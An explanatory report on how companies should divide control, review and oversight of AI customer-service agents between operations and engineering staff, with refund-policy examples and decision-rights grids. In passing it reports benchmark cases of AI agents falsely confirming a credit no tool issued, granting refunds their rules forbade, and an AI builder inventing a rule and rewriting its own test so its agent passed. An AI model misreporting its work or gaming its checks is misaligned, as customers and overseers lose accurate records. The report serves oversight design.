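# Who Should Control AI Customer Agents After Launch, and What Audit Tools They Need

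## What a customer agent is made of and what it means to control it

A customer agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that talks to a company's customers and can act for them, for example by changing a delivery address or issuing a refund. Earlier chatbots followed a script that a programmer laid out as a tree, with each answer from the customer leading down one branch. In a customer agent, the language model chooses the next step. Changing the agent's behaviour therefore requires changing the model's input, the software it can use, or the model itself.

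After launch, that work can fall to operations or engineering. Operations runs customer service day to day and includes support managers, quality reviewers and policy specialists. Engineering builds and maintains the software, integrations and model settings behind the agent. Companies divide the work differently, and much of the published advice on how to divide it comes from firms that sell tools to one of the two groups.

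### One refund request, step by step

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components of an agent: a model, instructions, and tools. Tools are software functions the agent can call to look something up or take an action. To see how the components fit together, suppose an online retailer accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks for a refund on headphones bought 20 days ago because they were disappointing.

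The software around the model first assembles a text for it to read. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions on which company the agent speaks for, how it should sound and what it must never do. The customer's message comes next. If the model identifies a refund request, it turns to the matching procedure, which gives step-by-step instructions in ordinary language for one kind of request. A refund procedure might require the agent to confirm who the customer is, find the order, compare the purchase date with the refund window and then offer or decline the refund. The length of that window, such as 30 days, may be written in the procedure itself or in the knowledge base, the company's store of help articles and policies, which the agent searches when it needs a fact.

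The agent now needs the purchase date, but the model cannot open the order database. It writes a request to run a tool, other software runs the tool, and the model reads the result as text. OpenAI separates tools that fetch data from tools that take action, and the refund case needs one of each: an order lookup and a function that moves money. Before the second tool runs, a guardrail can stop it. A guardrail is a limit that applies regardless of the procedure, usually because code enforces it. If the refund goes through, the model reads the confirmation and writes the reply. If something goes wrong, the agent hands the conversation to a person. OpenAI recommends a handover after repeated failures, such as several failed attempts to understand what the customer wants, and before risky actions, such as a large refund.

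The transcript is the text of the messages, which are all the customer sees. The trace is a fuller record that also includes the instructions in force, the documents retrieved, the tools called and the results returned. (Usage varies. In OpenAI's *Tracing*, a trace covers the steps within one turn, and the whole conversation is a session.) *Agentic process evidence*, by Kainan and Hershman (2026) of the software vendor JFrog, includes a made-up log of almost the same request, at a shop with a 14-day window. The customer asks about order 44119 after 20 days. The agent opens the refund policy file, looks up the order and, 16 seconds after the question, replies that the order is outside the window. A transcript would hold only the two messages. The log adds the file, the lookup, the agent's version number and the name of the model. It leaves out what the lookup returned, although the format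 has a place for that, so a reviewer could tell that the agent checked the order but not which date it found.

A transcript alone can mislead. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support-desk task in which a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but no connected tool can issue one. If the agent confirms the credit anyway, the transcript looks like good service, and only the trace would show that no credit was issued.

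### The layers, and the skill each one takes

Six parts of this machinery are open to change, and they call for different people.

| Layer | In the refund case | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The help article that states the refund window | Knowing the current policy, and finding every other page that repeats the old one |
| Procedures | The steps from identifying the customer to paying or declining | Knowing how staff handle the request and its exceptions, and writing so that the model has nothing to guess |
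| Tone | The wording of a refusal | An ear for customers and for the brand |
| Guardrails | A check that blocks refunds past the window or above a set sum | A judgement about risk to set the limit, and usually programming to enforce it |
| Tools | The order lookup and the refund function | Programming, and familiarity with the order and payment systems |
| Underlying model | The language model that reads all this and decides | Testing: running the same cases on the old and new models and comparing |

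The top three rows are mostly prose, and much of it already exists. OpenAI advises builders to write an agent's procedures from a company's existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank does this and keeps the resulting pieces as separately versioned modules.

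Few companies alter the model itself. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use or on trial, 14 of which used off-the-shelf models with no further training. In the accompanying survey, people wrote the prompts by hand for 79% of systems, some with a language model's help. The data cover agents of every kind from April to November 2025, so they are limited evidence about customer service in particular. They suggest that most companies control their agents through text and tools.

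Changing the model can still break an agent whose instructions were carefully written. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept an old model running because its replacement broke the agent's workflow. Gupta and colleagues report that Nubank had a problem when it moved a card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to the newer GPT-5. The older model had looked up customers' data before answering them, without being told to, but the newer one did not. Adding one instruction in plain English fixed this, but someone first had to notice the fault and trace it to the model.

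The table also puts procedures and guardrails in separate rows because a rule in a procedure is only something the model reads and usually follows. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E et al., 2026) had AI coding agents build support agents from the records of simulated companies, then tested them with simulated customers. When customers of the simulated airline politely asked for exceptions they had no right to, roughly nine in ten agents paid out, even when they had the rule that forbade it. The builders had left the refund and credit tools unrestricted and relied on the model to judge who qualified. Most of the few agents that refused had an enforced checklist of conditions. All the agents ran on the same underlying model, so the share may differ with other models, but the weakness lies in the design.

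A retail case in *LedgerAgent* (2026) has the opposite design. A customer wanted a tablet refunded to a credit card, but the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card already on the account. A policy check outside the model blocked the refund and sent back the reason, but only after the agent had told the customer that $989.70 would go to the card.

### What the instructions consist of

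In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) conclude that a system prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of the vendor's values, which is how people tend to read leaked prompts. They collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and sorted the paragraphs by function. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and protocol, meaning which function to call, when, and in what form. Formatting and style accounted for 12%, safety policy for 5%, and the assistant's persona for 3%. They also counted lines with emphatic markers such as NEVER or CRITICAL; 639 were about tool use and 56 about harmful content.

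The figures are rough. Outsiders extracted or reconstructed most of the files, and nobody can confirm that they are complete. An automated check of 48 sampled paragraphs found that 35 were sorted correctly. Chat and coding assistants make up nearly two thirds of the collection, and customer service is not among its categories, so the 58% should not be applied to a retailer's refund agent. The general picture probably still applies. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, puts the retail and airline rules into the system prompt word for word and gives a score of zero to an agent that breaks any of them, even if the customer got what they wanted.

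For five Anthropic models, Patsakis and colleagues compared the prompt that the company publishes with a leaked version. The published prompts averaged about 3,100 words, a third of them on safety policy. The leaked prompts averaged about 20,200 words, more than half of them on tools. A manager who reads only a short official summary of an agent's instructions may therefore miss most of what steers it. Even the full text will include instructions whose effect depends on software that the text only names.

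### Who is involved

The people who know a company's unwritten customer-service rules usually work in operations, while those who can connect a refund tool to the payment system work in engineering. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's builder has to ask for some of the rules. They had AI systems build customer-service agents from the kinds of records a business keeps: handbooks, support transcripts, and fee schedules in spreadsheets. In some tasks, they removed some of the rules from the records and gave them to a simulated client, who would answer if asked. The best AI system's agents passed 24% of the test conversations, against 82% for a version built by human experts. Among the reasons was that the AI systems rarely questioned the client and missed requirements that one question would have revealed.

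A third group, risk and compliance staff, checks that what the agent says and does stays within the law and the company's own limits. They matter most where mistakes are costly or the work is regulated. Nubank's agents, for instance, have mandatory compliance checks and, according to Gupta and colleagues, make no unconstrained decisions about credit or debt.

An outside vendor may also supply the platform, the model, or people. Sierra's *Serving customer experience and engineering teams* describes an agent as the joint work of customer experience, operations, engineering and marketing, along with a team of Sierra developers embedded with the client. Sierra sells to all of these departments, so it has a commercial interest in claiming that an agent belongs to many teams. Still, a vendor's embedded developer can end up knowing the agent better than any of the client's own employees.

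### Five decision rights, and answering for the result

"Control" covers at least five separate powers, or decision rights, over an agent, and a company can give each to different people.

The right to see means access to the transcripts, the traces and the instructions in force. Companies may restrict this access because the records contain customers' data. Nubank, for example, grants access to conversation logs by role and for a limited time, and audits that access. The right to edit means being able to change a draft of any layer in the table above. A person may have this right for help articles but not for refund limits.

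Approval is consent to a particular change. According to *BizAgentBench* (2026), approval for an agent to carry out a business operation is valid only if it covers the actual operation and its terms, comes from someone with the authority to give it, and is given before the operation. The same test works for changes to the agent. For example, a director who said in a meeting that the refund policy needs updating has not approved the new wording, because it had not been written yet.

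Release makes the changed version live for customers. The right to stop is the power to switch off the agent, or one part of it such as the refund tool, and send the affected customers to staff. Stopping needs to be quick, but the person who first notices a problem may not have the right to do it.

Answering for the result, which means explaining a mistake and correcting it, is separate from the five powers. A company can assign it to someone who has none of them. The record format of Kainan and Hershman requires an accountable owner for every process but makes human reviewers optional. In their refund example, the owner is a shared mailbox for the support platform, and no reviewer is listed. An auditor would know where to write but not who chose 14 days or who put the rule into the agent.

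### A refund window goes from 30 days to 14

Suppose the retailer shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, starting on the first of the month, and a policy specialist in operations corrects the help article that afternoon. Whether the agent follows the new rule depends on where else the old number appears. It may be in the refund procedure, a saved reply, an older article that the search still finds, or the code of the refund tool.

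Old rules can still affect agents after a company changes them. In tests by Devanathan and colleagues, agents that searched a company's raw documents scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower on requests under a changed rule than on requests under a brand-new one. The gap was 3 to 7 points for agents that worked from rewritten notes, because the new rule replaced the old one in the notes.

Updating the rule in only some places causes errors. If the procedure sets a 14-day limit but the tool still allows 30, a customer on day 20 may persuade the agent to give a refund that the policy no longer allows. If the tool enforces 14 days but an article still lists 30, the agent may promise a refund that then fails. The 30-day rule may also still apply to orders placed before the first of the month, much as an expired insurance policy still covers a past accident in an example from *BizAgentBench*. Someone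 has to decide whether it does and write the answer where the agent will read it.

The policy specialist can correct the article and, in some companies, the procedure. An engineer can change the limit in the refund tool but may not know about the new policy. Compliance staff may want to help decide how last month's orders are handled, and the vendor may run the system that makes any change live. Who can make the agent follow the new rule on the first of the month, and who would know if it didn't?

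## The arguments for operations, for engineering and for a shared arrangement

Even a new refund window takes work from both operations and engineering, so whichever function is in charge will need the other's help. Companies argue about who has the final say when the two disagree, who releases changes, and who judges whether the agent is doing well.

### The case for operations

Gladly's *Who should own AI in a customer experience team?* (2026) argues that operations should own the agent. Gladly, which sells an AI customer service platform, reports that among its own retail customers, the strongest predictor of how well the agent performed was whether one named person was responsible for the results, ahead of the model, the vendor or the number of integrations. It says this person should work in the customer experience team, close to the staff who take over failed conversations, and does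 not need to be an engineer.

Operations staff know the refund policy, including its unwritten exceptions. In the test by Shi and colleagues described earlier, AI systems that built agents without asking about such rules did badly. Operations also hears about failures early, because customers misled by the agent often go to a support employee next. If the person who spots the error can also correct the text, the correction does not have to wait behind an engineering team's other work.

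The time saved matters more when the text changes often. At a beauty retailer in Gladly's data, one person drove 202 workflow updates in 30 days as policies, products and customers' questions changed. One week had 131 of them, or almost 19 a day, and an engineering team that releases once a fortnight could not have kept up.

Gladly also describes two customers whose agents nobody was maintaining. One lost the employee who ran its agent and didn't hire a replacement. Updates stopped, and what Gladly calls the addressable resolution rate fell to 0.38%. The other had left its agent alone for almost a year, and its resolution rate varied between 6% and 20%. The rate reached 48.9% within two months of one person taking over the agent.

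These stories support a weaker conclusion than Gladly draws. They give some evidence for having an owner, but very little about which department the owner should come from. At the company that recovered, the new owner also opened new channels, refreshed the knowledge base and added new uses. Management had probably decided to invest in the agent again, and nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the owner and how much from the investment. At the company that collapsed, nobody owned the agent. An engineer with the same hours and brief as an operations owner might also have kept its procedures current.

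### The case for engineering

Making 131 changes in a week may alarm an engineer. Gladly does not report how anyone tested them or how many made something worse. In an interview for *Gartner to CX Leaders* (Fisher, 2026), Kathy Ross, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that a support employee may serve 30 to 45 customers in a shift, while an AI agent can talk to thousands at once. One fault in the agent can therefore spread across the customer base within minutes.

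Wilkinson (2026), in *The CX AI Risk Most Teams Still Cannot See*, concludes that four groups should share control. Customer experience staff should set the standards, such as when the agent hands over to a person and what quality is acceptable. Technology staff should run the agent, managing its integrations and releases and monitoring its performance. Security staff should control what the agent can reach, and risk and compliance staff should decide which actions need extra controls.

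The technical argument is that a change to one part of a system prompt can affect the agent's behavior elsewhere. Programmers can divide code into parts and test each one separately, but the whole system prompt is part of the model's input in every conversation. A line added to soften refund refusals may therefore also change how the agent talks about a late parcel. Customer-facing agents are especially exposed to this problem. Pan and colleagues found that the longest prompts, some above 10,000 tokens (very roughly 7,500 words), typically belong to agents that deal with outside clients. Such prompts often grow gradually as teams add exceptions and policy limits. Adding one sentence was enough to repair Nubank's card-delivery agent, and adding a badly chosen one could do as much harm.

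Many of the safeguards on an agent are also outside its text. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, six let the agent read data but not change it. Three ran it in a sandbox, a separate environment where mistakes do not reach the live system, and one put its own software between the agent and the production tools. Another team gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could still bypass them where tools or documents had conflicting permissions. A support manager could not have built any of these protections and would have struggled to notice the conflicting permissions.

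Still, nearly all of this supports testing, careful release and restricted access, and operations staff could follow the same practices if the software enforced them. Engineers also have no special training in deciding whether a customer whose parcel arrived on day 13 deserves an extra week. Wilkinson leaves such standards to customer experience staff. Ross recommends that operations and technology leaders oversee the agent, and rules out only frontline people managers, whose strength is developing staff.

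This side also relies on sources with commercial interests. Wilkinson draws on CallMiner, which sells software for analysing customer conversations, and on ServiceNow, which sells a product for tracking a company's agents and their identities.

### Dividing the agent by layer, or giving it a team

If operations knows the rules and engineering knows the systems, the obvious arrangement is to divide control between them. Decagon's *Agent Operating Procedures* (2025) describes a product designed for this, in which business staff write the procedures in ordinary language while engineers keep control of the core systems and enforce rules there. Decagon sells customer agents and offers this as an alternative to agents built by outside consultants, whose logic the client cannot see or easily change.

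Gladly objects to shared ownership in general, warning that changes end up needing five approvals and that everyone knows about faults nobody is assigned to fix. This is a fair warning when two departments share one layer, but it applies less when each layer has a single owner. Gladly's own model also relies on engineers for integration work.

When departments split control of an agent, it is weakest where their layers meet. For example, the refund article and the refund tool can disagree even when each department has done its own job.

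D'Onofrio (2026), who works with customers at Decagon, deals with this in *What we've learned about designing AI-ready CX teams* by appointing an AI Programs Lead. This person is responsible for the agent's results, sets priorities and documents how the company reviews and approves changes to procedures. Service experts write the procedures, and a technical lead manages the connections to other systems. Pine (2025), writing for the vendor Ada in *The AI customer service organization of the future*, goes further and recommends a permanent team with its own director. Its integrations engineer either works inside the team or belongs to engineering and reports partly to the team.

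Intercom's *2026 customer service planning series* would move some technical work into customer service. It describes four roles. The AI operations lead monitors and adjusts the agent, the knowledge manager keeps the articles current, and the conversation designer shapes the agent's tone and turns procedures into instructions. The support automation specialist builds the actions, such as refunds, and works with engineering when a system needs to change. Intercom warns that without an owner, a 2% dip in performance becomes a 10% drop within days, but it gives no data for this.

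| Vendor | Who leads | Staffing | Who checks quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladly | One named owner in customer experience | 0.5 to 1 dedicated person, with engineering support | The owner, every week |
| Intercom | AI operations lead in support | Four roles at 5 to 10 hours a week each, becoming full-time once AI handles 50–70% of volume | The AI operations lead |
| Pine, for Ada | Director of a dedicated team | Five roles and an engineer at full size | A quality specialist in the team |
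| D’Onofrio, for Decagon | AI Programs Lead | Existing staff at first, with distinct roles later | The existing quality team |

Intercom's four roles start at five to ten hours a week each, or 20 to 40 hours in total, which is about the same as Gladly's 0.5 to 1 person. As the agent grows, however, Intercom expects four full-time jobs, whereas Gladly reports that 0.5 to 1 person is typical across the customers it studied. Neither gives the number of conversations behind its figure, so a company cannot easily scale the advice to its own size.

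All four vendors expect customer service staff to run the platforms they sell. A client that assigns someone to look after the product is more likely to get good results and renew the contract. The advice may still be sound, but none of the four had much reason to ask whether an engineering team would do the job better.

The vendors broadly agree that operations should look after knowledge, procedures and tone, and that someone technical should build the tools. Wilkinson could accept most of that. The open dispute is over who should control guardrails, release and monitoring.

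### Who owns agents in practice

Surveys of AI in general find no settled owner. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 28% of organisations hold security or IT responsible when an agent does something unintended, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners. Another 15% are unsure. ITPro's *Businesses still don’t know who’s accountable for AI at executive level* reports a Gartner survey of more than 1,800 executives on who is primarily accountable for AI. The chief information officer came first with 25%, followed by an AI leader with 16% and the head of a business unit with 12%.

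Technical functions are ahead in both surveys, but the executives were answering about much more than refund agents. In customer service, some of the work is moving to support staff. Intercom's *The 2026 Customer Service Transformation Report* found that in 40% of teams, support employees were spending more time training and improving AI systems.

Pan and colleagues looked more closely at how companies build and check agents. Besides interviewing the 20 teams, they collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned systems in use or on trial. Their best-known figure on checking is that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation. That is 23 of 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices, so it shows only how many teams use human evaluation at all. Sixteen of the 31 also chose evaluation by a language model. The interviews give some support to the claim that teams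 depend mainly on human evaluation, because every team that used a model as a judge paired it with human review.

Domain experts, operators and end users did the human evaluation. Engineers who build agents therefore already rely on others to tell them whether the output is right, which is an argument for sharing control. The study is less informative about the views of operations staff, because its interviewees were machine-learning and software engineers and its survey went out through AI conferences, an online course on agents and professional networks. When 29 respondents ranked their difficulties, 11 put technical performance first and only one chose transparency and governance, the category that includes liability for an agent's decisions. A head of customer service might well have answered differently. Also, just over half of the deployed agents served a company's own employees, and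 only 40% served outside customers.

None of the study's 13 findings compares agents run by operations with agents run by engineering. Gladly compares having an owner with having none. None of the sources cited so far has tested the ownership models against each other on similar requests, using the same measure of success. A rough comparison exists for an older technology.

### The precedent of robotic process automation

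In the 2010s, companies had much the same dispute over robotic process automation (RPA), software that logs in to a company's systems with its own password and works through the screens as an employee would, following fixed rules. Staff could set up an RPA "robot" by dragging and linking icons, without programming. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes how the dispute went at the British mobile operator O2.

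In 2010 Wayne Butterfield, O2's head of back-office services, tried out a software robot on two tasks, one of which was moving a customer's number to a new SIM card. The robot processed so many transactions that the fraud and security team went looking for an intruder, and Butterfield nearly lost his job. The IT team was already hostile. It had its own automation system and took the new software for a fragile tool that merely recorded what happened on a screen. O2 therefore tried IT's system on two tasks as well, including the SIM swap. Both approaches worked, and neither took longer than three weeks. The forecast financial benefit over three years was nearly £1 million for the back office's robots and nothing for IT's system.

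That comparison made the operations option look cheaper than it was. IT's version included the cost of developers, while the back office reassigned people it already employed and counted the effect on its budget as zero. A company can make the same mistake today when it compares "half a person in support" with an engineering project.

Two back-office employees who had never automated anything learned to automate processes from start to finish in about three months. With a third colleague, they then automated 15 core processes, which made up about 35% of back-office transactions.

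In *The IT Function and Robotic Process Automation*, Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015) compare O2 with five other organisations. A common motive for automating was impatience with the wait for IT. Leeds Building Society, a British mortgage and savings lender, was used to waiting 9 to 18 months for a change but had its robots working in six to eight weeks. Operations usually led, with IT helping and checking. At O2 and a large utility, operations started on a small scale without IT, and use grew quickly only once IT was involved and satisfied. At a hospital trust in Birmingham, the IT director started the programme and kept it within IT for more than eight years. Willcocks and colleagues found that none of these arrangements seemed to reduce the benefits, and concluded that skills mattered much more to a programme than which department it belonged to.

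All six cases were successes, so they cannot show whether a bad arrangement ruined a project elsewhere. Blue Prism, which sold RPA software, also sponsored the research. An RPA robot follows fixed rules and passes exceptions to a person, so staff can check its output against a known answer. But a customer agent chooses its own next step, and a manager who rewrites a procedure cannot foresee every conversation it will affect. Customer agents therefore probably need more technical scrutiny than O2's robots did. The history of O2 and the utility still seems a fair guide to the politics, in which operations could start alone but needed IT to grow.

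### Which function can oversee the agent

Another way to test the three positions is to ask what a person needs in order to oversee an AI system at all. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight is effective if and only if the person has four things:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
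- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do and when
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and that oversight is effective when the overseer has this responsibility and fitting intentions. They had high-risk systems in mind and did not measure which overseers do better, but their definition is still a useful checklist for overseeing a refund agent.

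Engineering has causal power over tools, coded guardrails and usually the choice of model, while operations has only the power the platform gives it. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. A support manager who can report bad refunds but cannot switch off the refund tool has little more control than that. Lacking control may also change how people see their own role. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable and less connected to its crash than those who did have a choice.

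Operations and engineering each have part of the knowledge that oversight requires. An overseer must understand what the system is doing, which interventions are possible and what each would cause. Engineers who can read a trace are more likely to understand these things, though a technical job doesn't guarantee it. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, reported in ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*, two-thirds had to answer for AI systems that they could not realistically supervise. An overseer must also know which outcomes are desirable, and operations staff know more about that when the agent handles refunds and complaints.

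Self-control depends more on the job than on the department. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion, time pressure and automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output instead of checking it, as threats to it. They add that people become careless after a long run without trouble. Both an engineer on call at night and someone who reviews conversations for five hours a week between other duties face all these risks.

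Fitting intentions are a problem for both operations and engineering. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and 91% reported pressure from executives to implement AI. A leader who has promised savings has a reason to judge a doubtful conversation leniently. Engineers also have a reason to find no fault with a version they have just released. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, although motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

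The shared arrangement is stronger on power and knowledge, because neither operations nor engineering alone has enough of either to manage the whole agent. But sharing control does not change the departments' intentions, and if both want the launch to look like a success, they can agree to overlook the same problem.

### Whoever edits the agent should not be its only judge

Sterz and colleagues call this problem role conflict. In their example, an HR manager has to invite the best candidates to interview and also check an AI system's selection for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker. A support manager with a target for the self-service rate faces a similar conflict when judging whether conversations that closed without a human were handled well. A customer who was owed a refund but gave up without getting it may count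 towards the target.

An editor can also misjudge the agent in good faith. A specialist who misread the refund policy when writing the procedure will probably apply the same misreading when reviewing the resulting conversations.

Most of the recommended roles fall short on this point. Gladly's owner updates the agent and reviews its performance. Intercom's AI operations lead reviews conversations, adjusts the guardrails and reports the results to management. Wilkinson has technology staff handle both releases and monitoring, which creates the same conflict in another department. Pine recommends a separate quality specialist but puts that person on the team whose work they judge. D'Onofrio makes the best of these suggestions, which is to have the existing quality team check the agent's conversations as well as human ones. Those reviewers did not write the procedures, though they may still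 report to the manager who promised the savings.

This concern is older than language models. Kevin Mowles, who ran the RPA work at Leeds Building Society from the business side, told Willcocks and colleagues that companies that improvise without proper controls and "segregation of duties" can leave themselves exposed.

If every edit had to wait for an outsider's approval, the beauty retailer could not have made 131 changes in a week. An outsider who does not know the policy may also judge badly. But a reviewer can read a sample of last week's conversations without delaying this week's edits. A correction to opening hours needs less approval before release than a new refund limit does. The reviewer can also come from operations, as long as they did not write the procedures and have no target that depends on the result of the review. At a company with the equivalent of half a full-time employee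 on the agent, a colleague from another team might do the review in a few hours a month.

The support for using separate reviewers is mostly common sense. Sterz and colleagues illustrate role conflict with an example but do not report a trial in which separate reviewers caught more errors. A separate review takes only a few hours of someone's time, so a company need not wait for such a trial.

### The three arrangements, right by right

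The grids below apply the five decision rights to each layer. They follow the positions of Gladly, Wilkinson and D'Onofrio where those are explicit, and otherwise reflect a judgement about who has the necessary skill. An outside vendor that runs the platform may hold some of engineering's cells, particularly for the model.

Operations and engineering can both see every layer in all three arrangements, because neither can trace a fault without the full record. An independent reviewer should also be able to see every layer but not edit any. In the shared arrangement, the agent lead alone answers for results. The lead approves changes to procedures, guardrails, tools and the model, so they can hold back a new 14-day procedure until the refund tool has the same limit.

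In the shared arrangement, either operations or engineering can stop the agent, since a needless stop usually does less harm than an hour of wrong refunds. Stopping the agent means going back to an earlier model or sending customers to staff. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after overriding a system may hesitate to override it, so a stop should require little paperwork.

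| Operations leads | See | Edit | Approve | Release | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Both | Operations | Operations | Operations | Operations |
| Procedures | Both | Operations | Operations | Operations | Operations |
| Tone | Both | Operations | Operations | Operations | Operations |
| Guardrails | Both | Operations sets limits, engineering codes them | Operations and compliance | Operations | Operations |
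| Tools | Both | Engineering | Operations | Engineering | Operations |
| Underlying model | Both | Engineering | Operations | Engineering | Operations |

| Engineering leads | See | Edit | Approve | Release | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Both | Operations | Operations | Engineering | Engineering |
| Procedures | Both | Engineering, to operations' standards | Engineering | Engineering | Engineering |
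| Tone | Both | Engineering, to operations' standards | Operations | Engineering | Engineering |
| Guardrails | Both | Engineering | Compliance | Engineering | Engineering |
| Tools | Both | Engineering | Engineering and security | Engineering | Engineering |
| Underlying model | Both | Engineering | Engineering | Engineering | Engineering |

| Shared | See | Edit | Approve | Release | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
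| Knowledge | Both | Operations | Operations | Operations | Either |
| Procedures | Both | Operations | Agent lead | Operations | Either |
| Tone | Both | Operations | Operations | Operations | Either |
| Guardrails | Both | Engineering | Agent lead and compliance | Engineering | Either |
| Tools | Both | Engineering | Agent lead and security | Engineering | Either |
| Underlying model | Both | Engineering | Agent lead | Engineering | Either |

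## How staff who do not write code change an agent's behaviour

In all three arrangements, operations staff edit the help articles, and in two they also edit the procedures. Staff who do not write code can change an agent by correcting its knowledge base, writing its procedures, or adding external rules that correct its output. A model can also learn from how these staff handle requests themselves.

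### Correcting the knowledge base

The simplest way for staff to change an agent's behaviour is to edit a help article. The correction takes effect the next time the agent's search finds the article, without retraining the model. Sierra's *Meet Agent Studio* describes a clothing brand whose customer enquiries rose by 65% because of international shipping delays. The customer experience team updated the agent's knowledge straight away and maintained service without adding staff.

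After staff change the refund window in one article, another, such as a page about returning gifts, may still give the old one. Sierra's software flags "knowledge gaps", where an answer is missing or incomplete, but it may miss a contradiction between two articles, because each can look complete.

A language model can look for contradictions, though it raises many false alarms. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) had two models search companies' privacy policies for statements that contradicted each other. With the best combination of model and prompt, only 26.3% of the reported contradictions were real. None of the real contradictions was found by every combination, so a single pass probably misses some. Help articles are simpler than privacy policies and newer models may do better, but a specialist changing the refund window should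 still start with an ordinary text search for "30 days", "thirty days" and "a month".

### Writing a procedure in ordinary language

Each of Decagon's Agent Operating Procedures has a name, entry conditions that set when the agent uses it, and a series of steps, which can include tool calls. Decagon's software turns the procedure's text into a structured workflow.

Decagon advises staff who are adapting a procedure written for human employees to break it into steps, list the data each step needs, and define every point where the procedure branches. They should also state what counts as success and when the agent should hand over to a person. The hardest part is filling in what the human version leaves out. "Verify the customer's identity" is enough for a trained employee, but an agent's instructions must specify which details to ask for, how many attempts to allow, and what to do if they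 all fail.

Sierra's equivalent is a journey, whose steps can consult an article, call another system or ask the customer for information. A step can vary by channel, for example by sending a sign-in link in a chat but a code during a phone call. In Sierra's *Agent Studio 2.0* (2025), staff assemble journeys from building blocks, and the company criticises lists of standard operating procedures because they "tend to degrade as they scale", but gives no measurements. Sierra has a commercial interest in this criticism because its rivals sell something close to such lists.

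Both vendors also offer AI that drafts the changes. Sierra's *Agents as a Service* introduces Ghostwriter, which builds an agent from uploaded procedures, call transcripts, recordings and photos of whiteboards. In *Why we built Decagon Duet on Agent Operating Procedures*, Decagon co-founder Sreenivas (2026) explains that Duet analyses transcripts and suggests changes. These products shift staff time from writing to reviewing.

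Tests by Shi and colleagues at Sierra and Princeton show why the review matters. Their AI builders searched a company's records by keyword instead of reading them. In the largest collection, about 1,700 files, each builder opened fewer than 80. One builder could not find a document that the records cited, so it invented the missing rule, wrote that rule into its own test and adjusted the agent until it passed. Where a simulated client held some of the rules, builders that asked no questions scored 0.16 on average, and those that asked at least four scored 0.50. The builders that asked may have been more careful in other ways. Even so, a reviewer should ask where each rule in a draft came from, and be suspicious of a complicated draft if its builder asked no questions.

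### The refund-window edit, written out

Suppose the retailer's new 14-day refund window starts on 1 June. Under the old procedure, the agent offers a refund if the customer bought the item in the last 30 days and otherwise declines. The obvious edit, replacing 30 with 14, can go wrong in at least two ways.

A conflicting help article can change an agent's answer. Suppose a customer asks how to return headphones bought 20 days ago. The agent's procedure allows returns within 14 days, but its search for return instructions also finds an old gift page that allows 30. With both limits in its input, the model may correctly decline the refund, offer one it shouldn't, or decline but link to the page with the 30-day limit.

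The other is an exception that nobody wrote down. A second customer bought the same headphones on 20 May, when the shop was still promising 30 days, and asks for a refund on 9 June. The managers meant the new window to cover only purchases from 1 June onwards, but they told the support team this only in a meeting. The agent declines the refund because the exception isn't in any text it reads. Searching for contradictions would not reveal this mistake if all those texts give the window as 14 days.

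A safer version of the procedure looks like this:

> **Refund for an unwanted item**
>
> **Use when:** the customer wants to return an item that works as described. For a faulty or wrong item, use the procedure "Faulty or wrong item".
>
> 1. Ask for the order number and the email address on the order. If they do not match after two attempts, hand over to a person.
> 2. Look up the order and read the purchase date. Do not rely on a date the customer gives.
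> 3. Use a refund window of 14 days for purchases made on or after 1 June and 30 days for earlier purchases.
> 4. Count the days from the purchase date to today. If the order is within its window, offer a refund to the original payment method. Otherwise, tell the customer which window applies and decline.
> 5. If the customer accepts, run the refund tool. Do not say that the refund has gone through until the tool confirms it.
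> 6. If the tool refuses a refund that step 4 allows, or if the customer mentions a page with a different window, hand over to a person.

Step 3 contains the missing exception. Step 6 covers the case where an engineer has set a flat 14-day limit in the refund tool, which would block a refund for the customer who bought in May. Step 6 helps with the gift page only if the customer mentions it, so someone still has to correct the page.

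The exception is needed only until 30 June, when the 30-day window closes for items bought on 31 May, so the specialist can delete the second half of step 3 in July. Teams easily forget to delete old exceptions, which then pile up.

### Which of two conflicting rules the model follows

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested what models do when their instructions conflict. The researchers gave 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) small software tasks with up to five incompatible instructions, such as different ways to write the name of a data field. They kept the wording the same but changed whether each instruction came from the system prompt, the user, a tool's result or a saved note. They used code to score almost 1.9 million replies.

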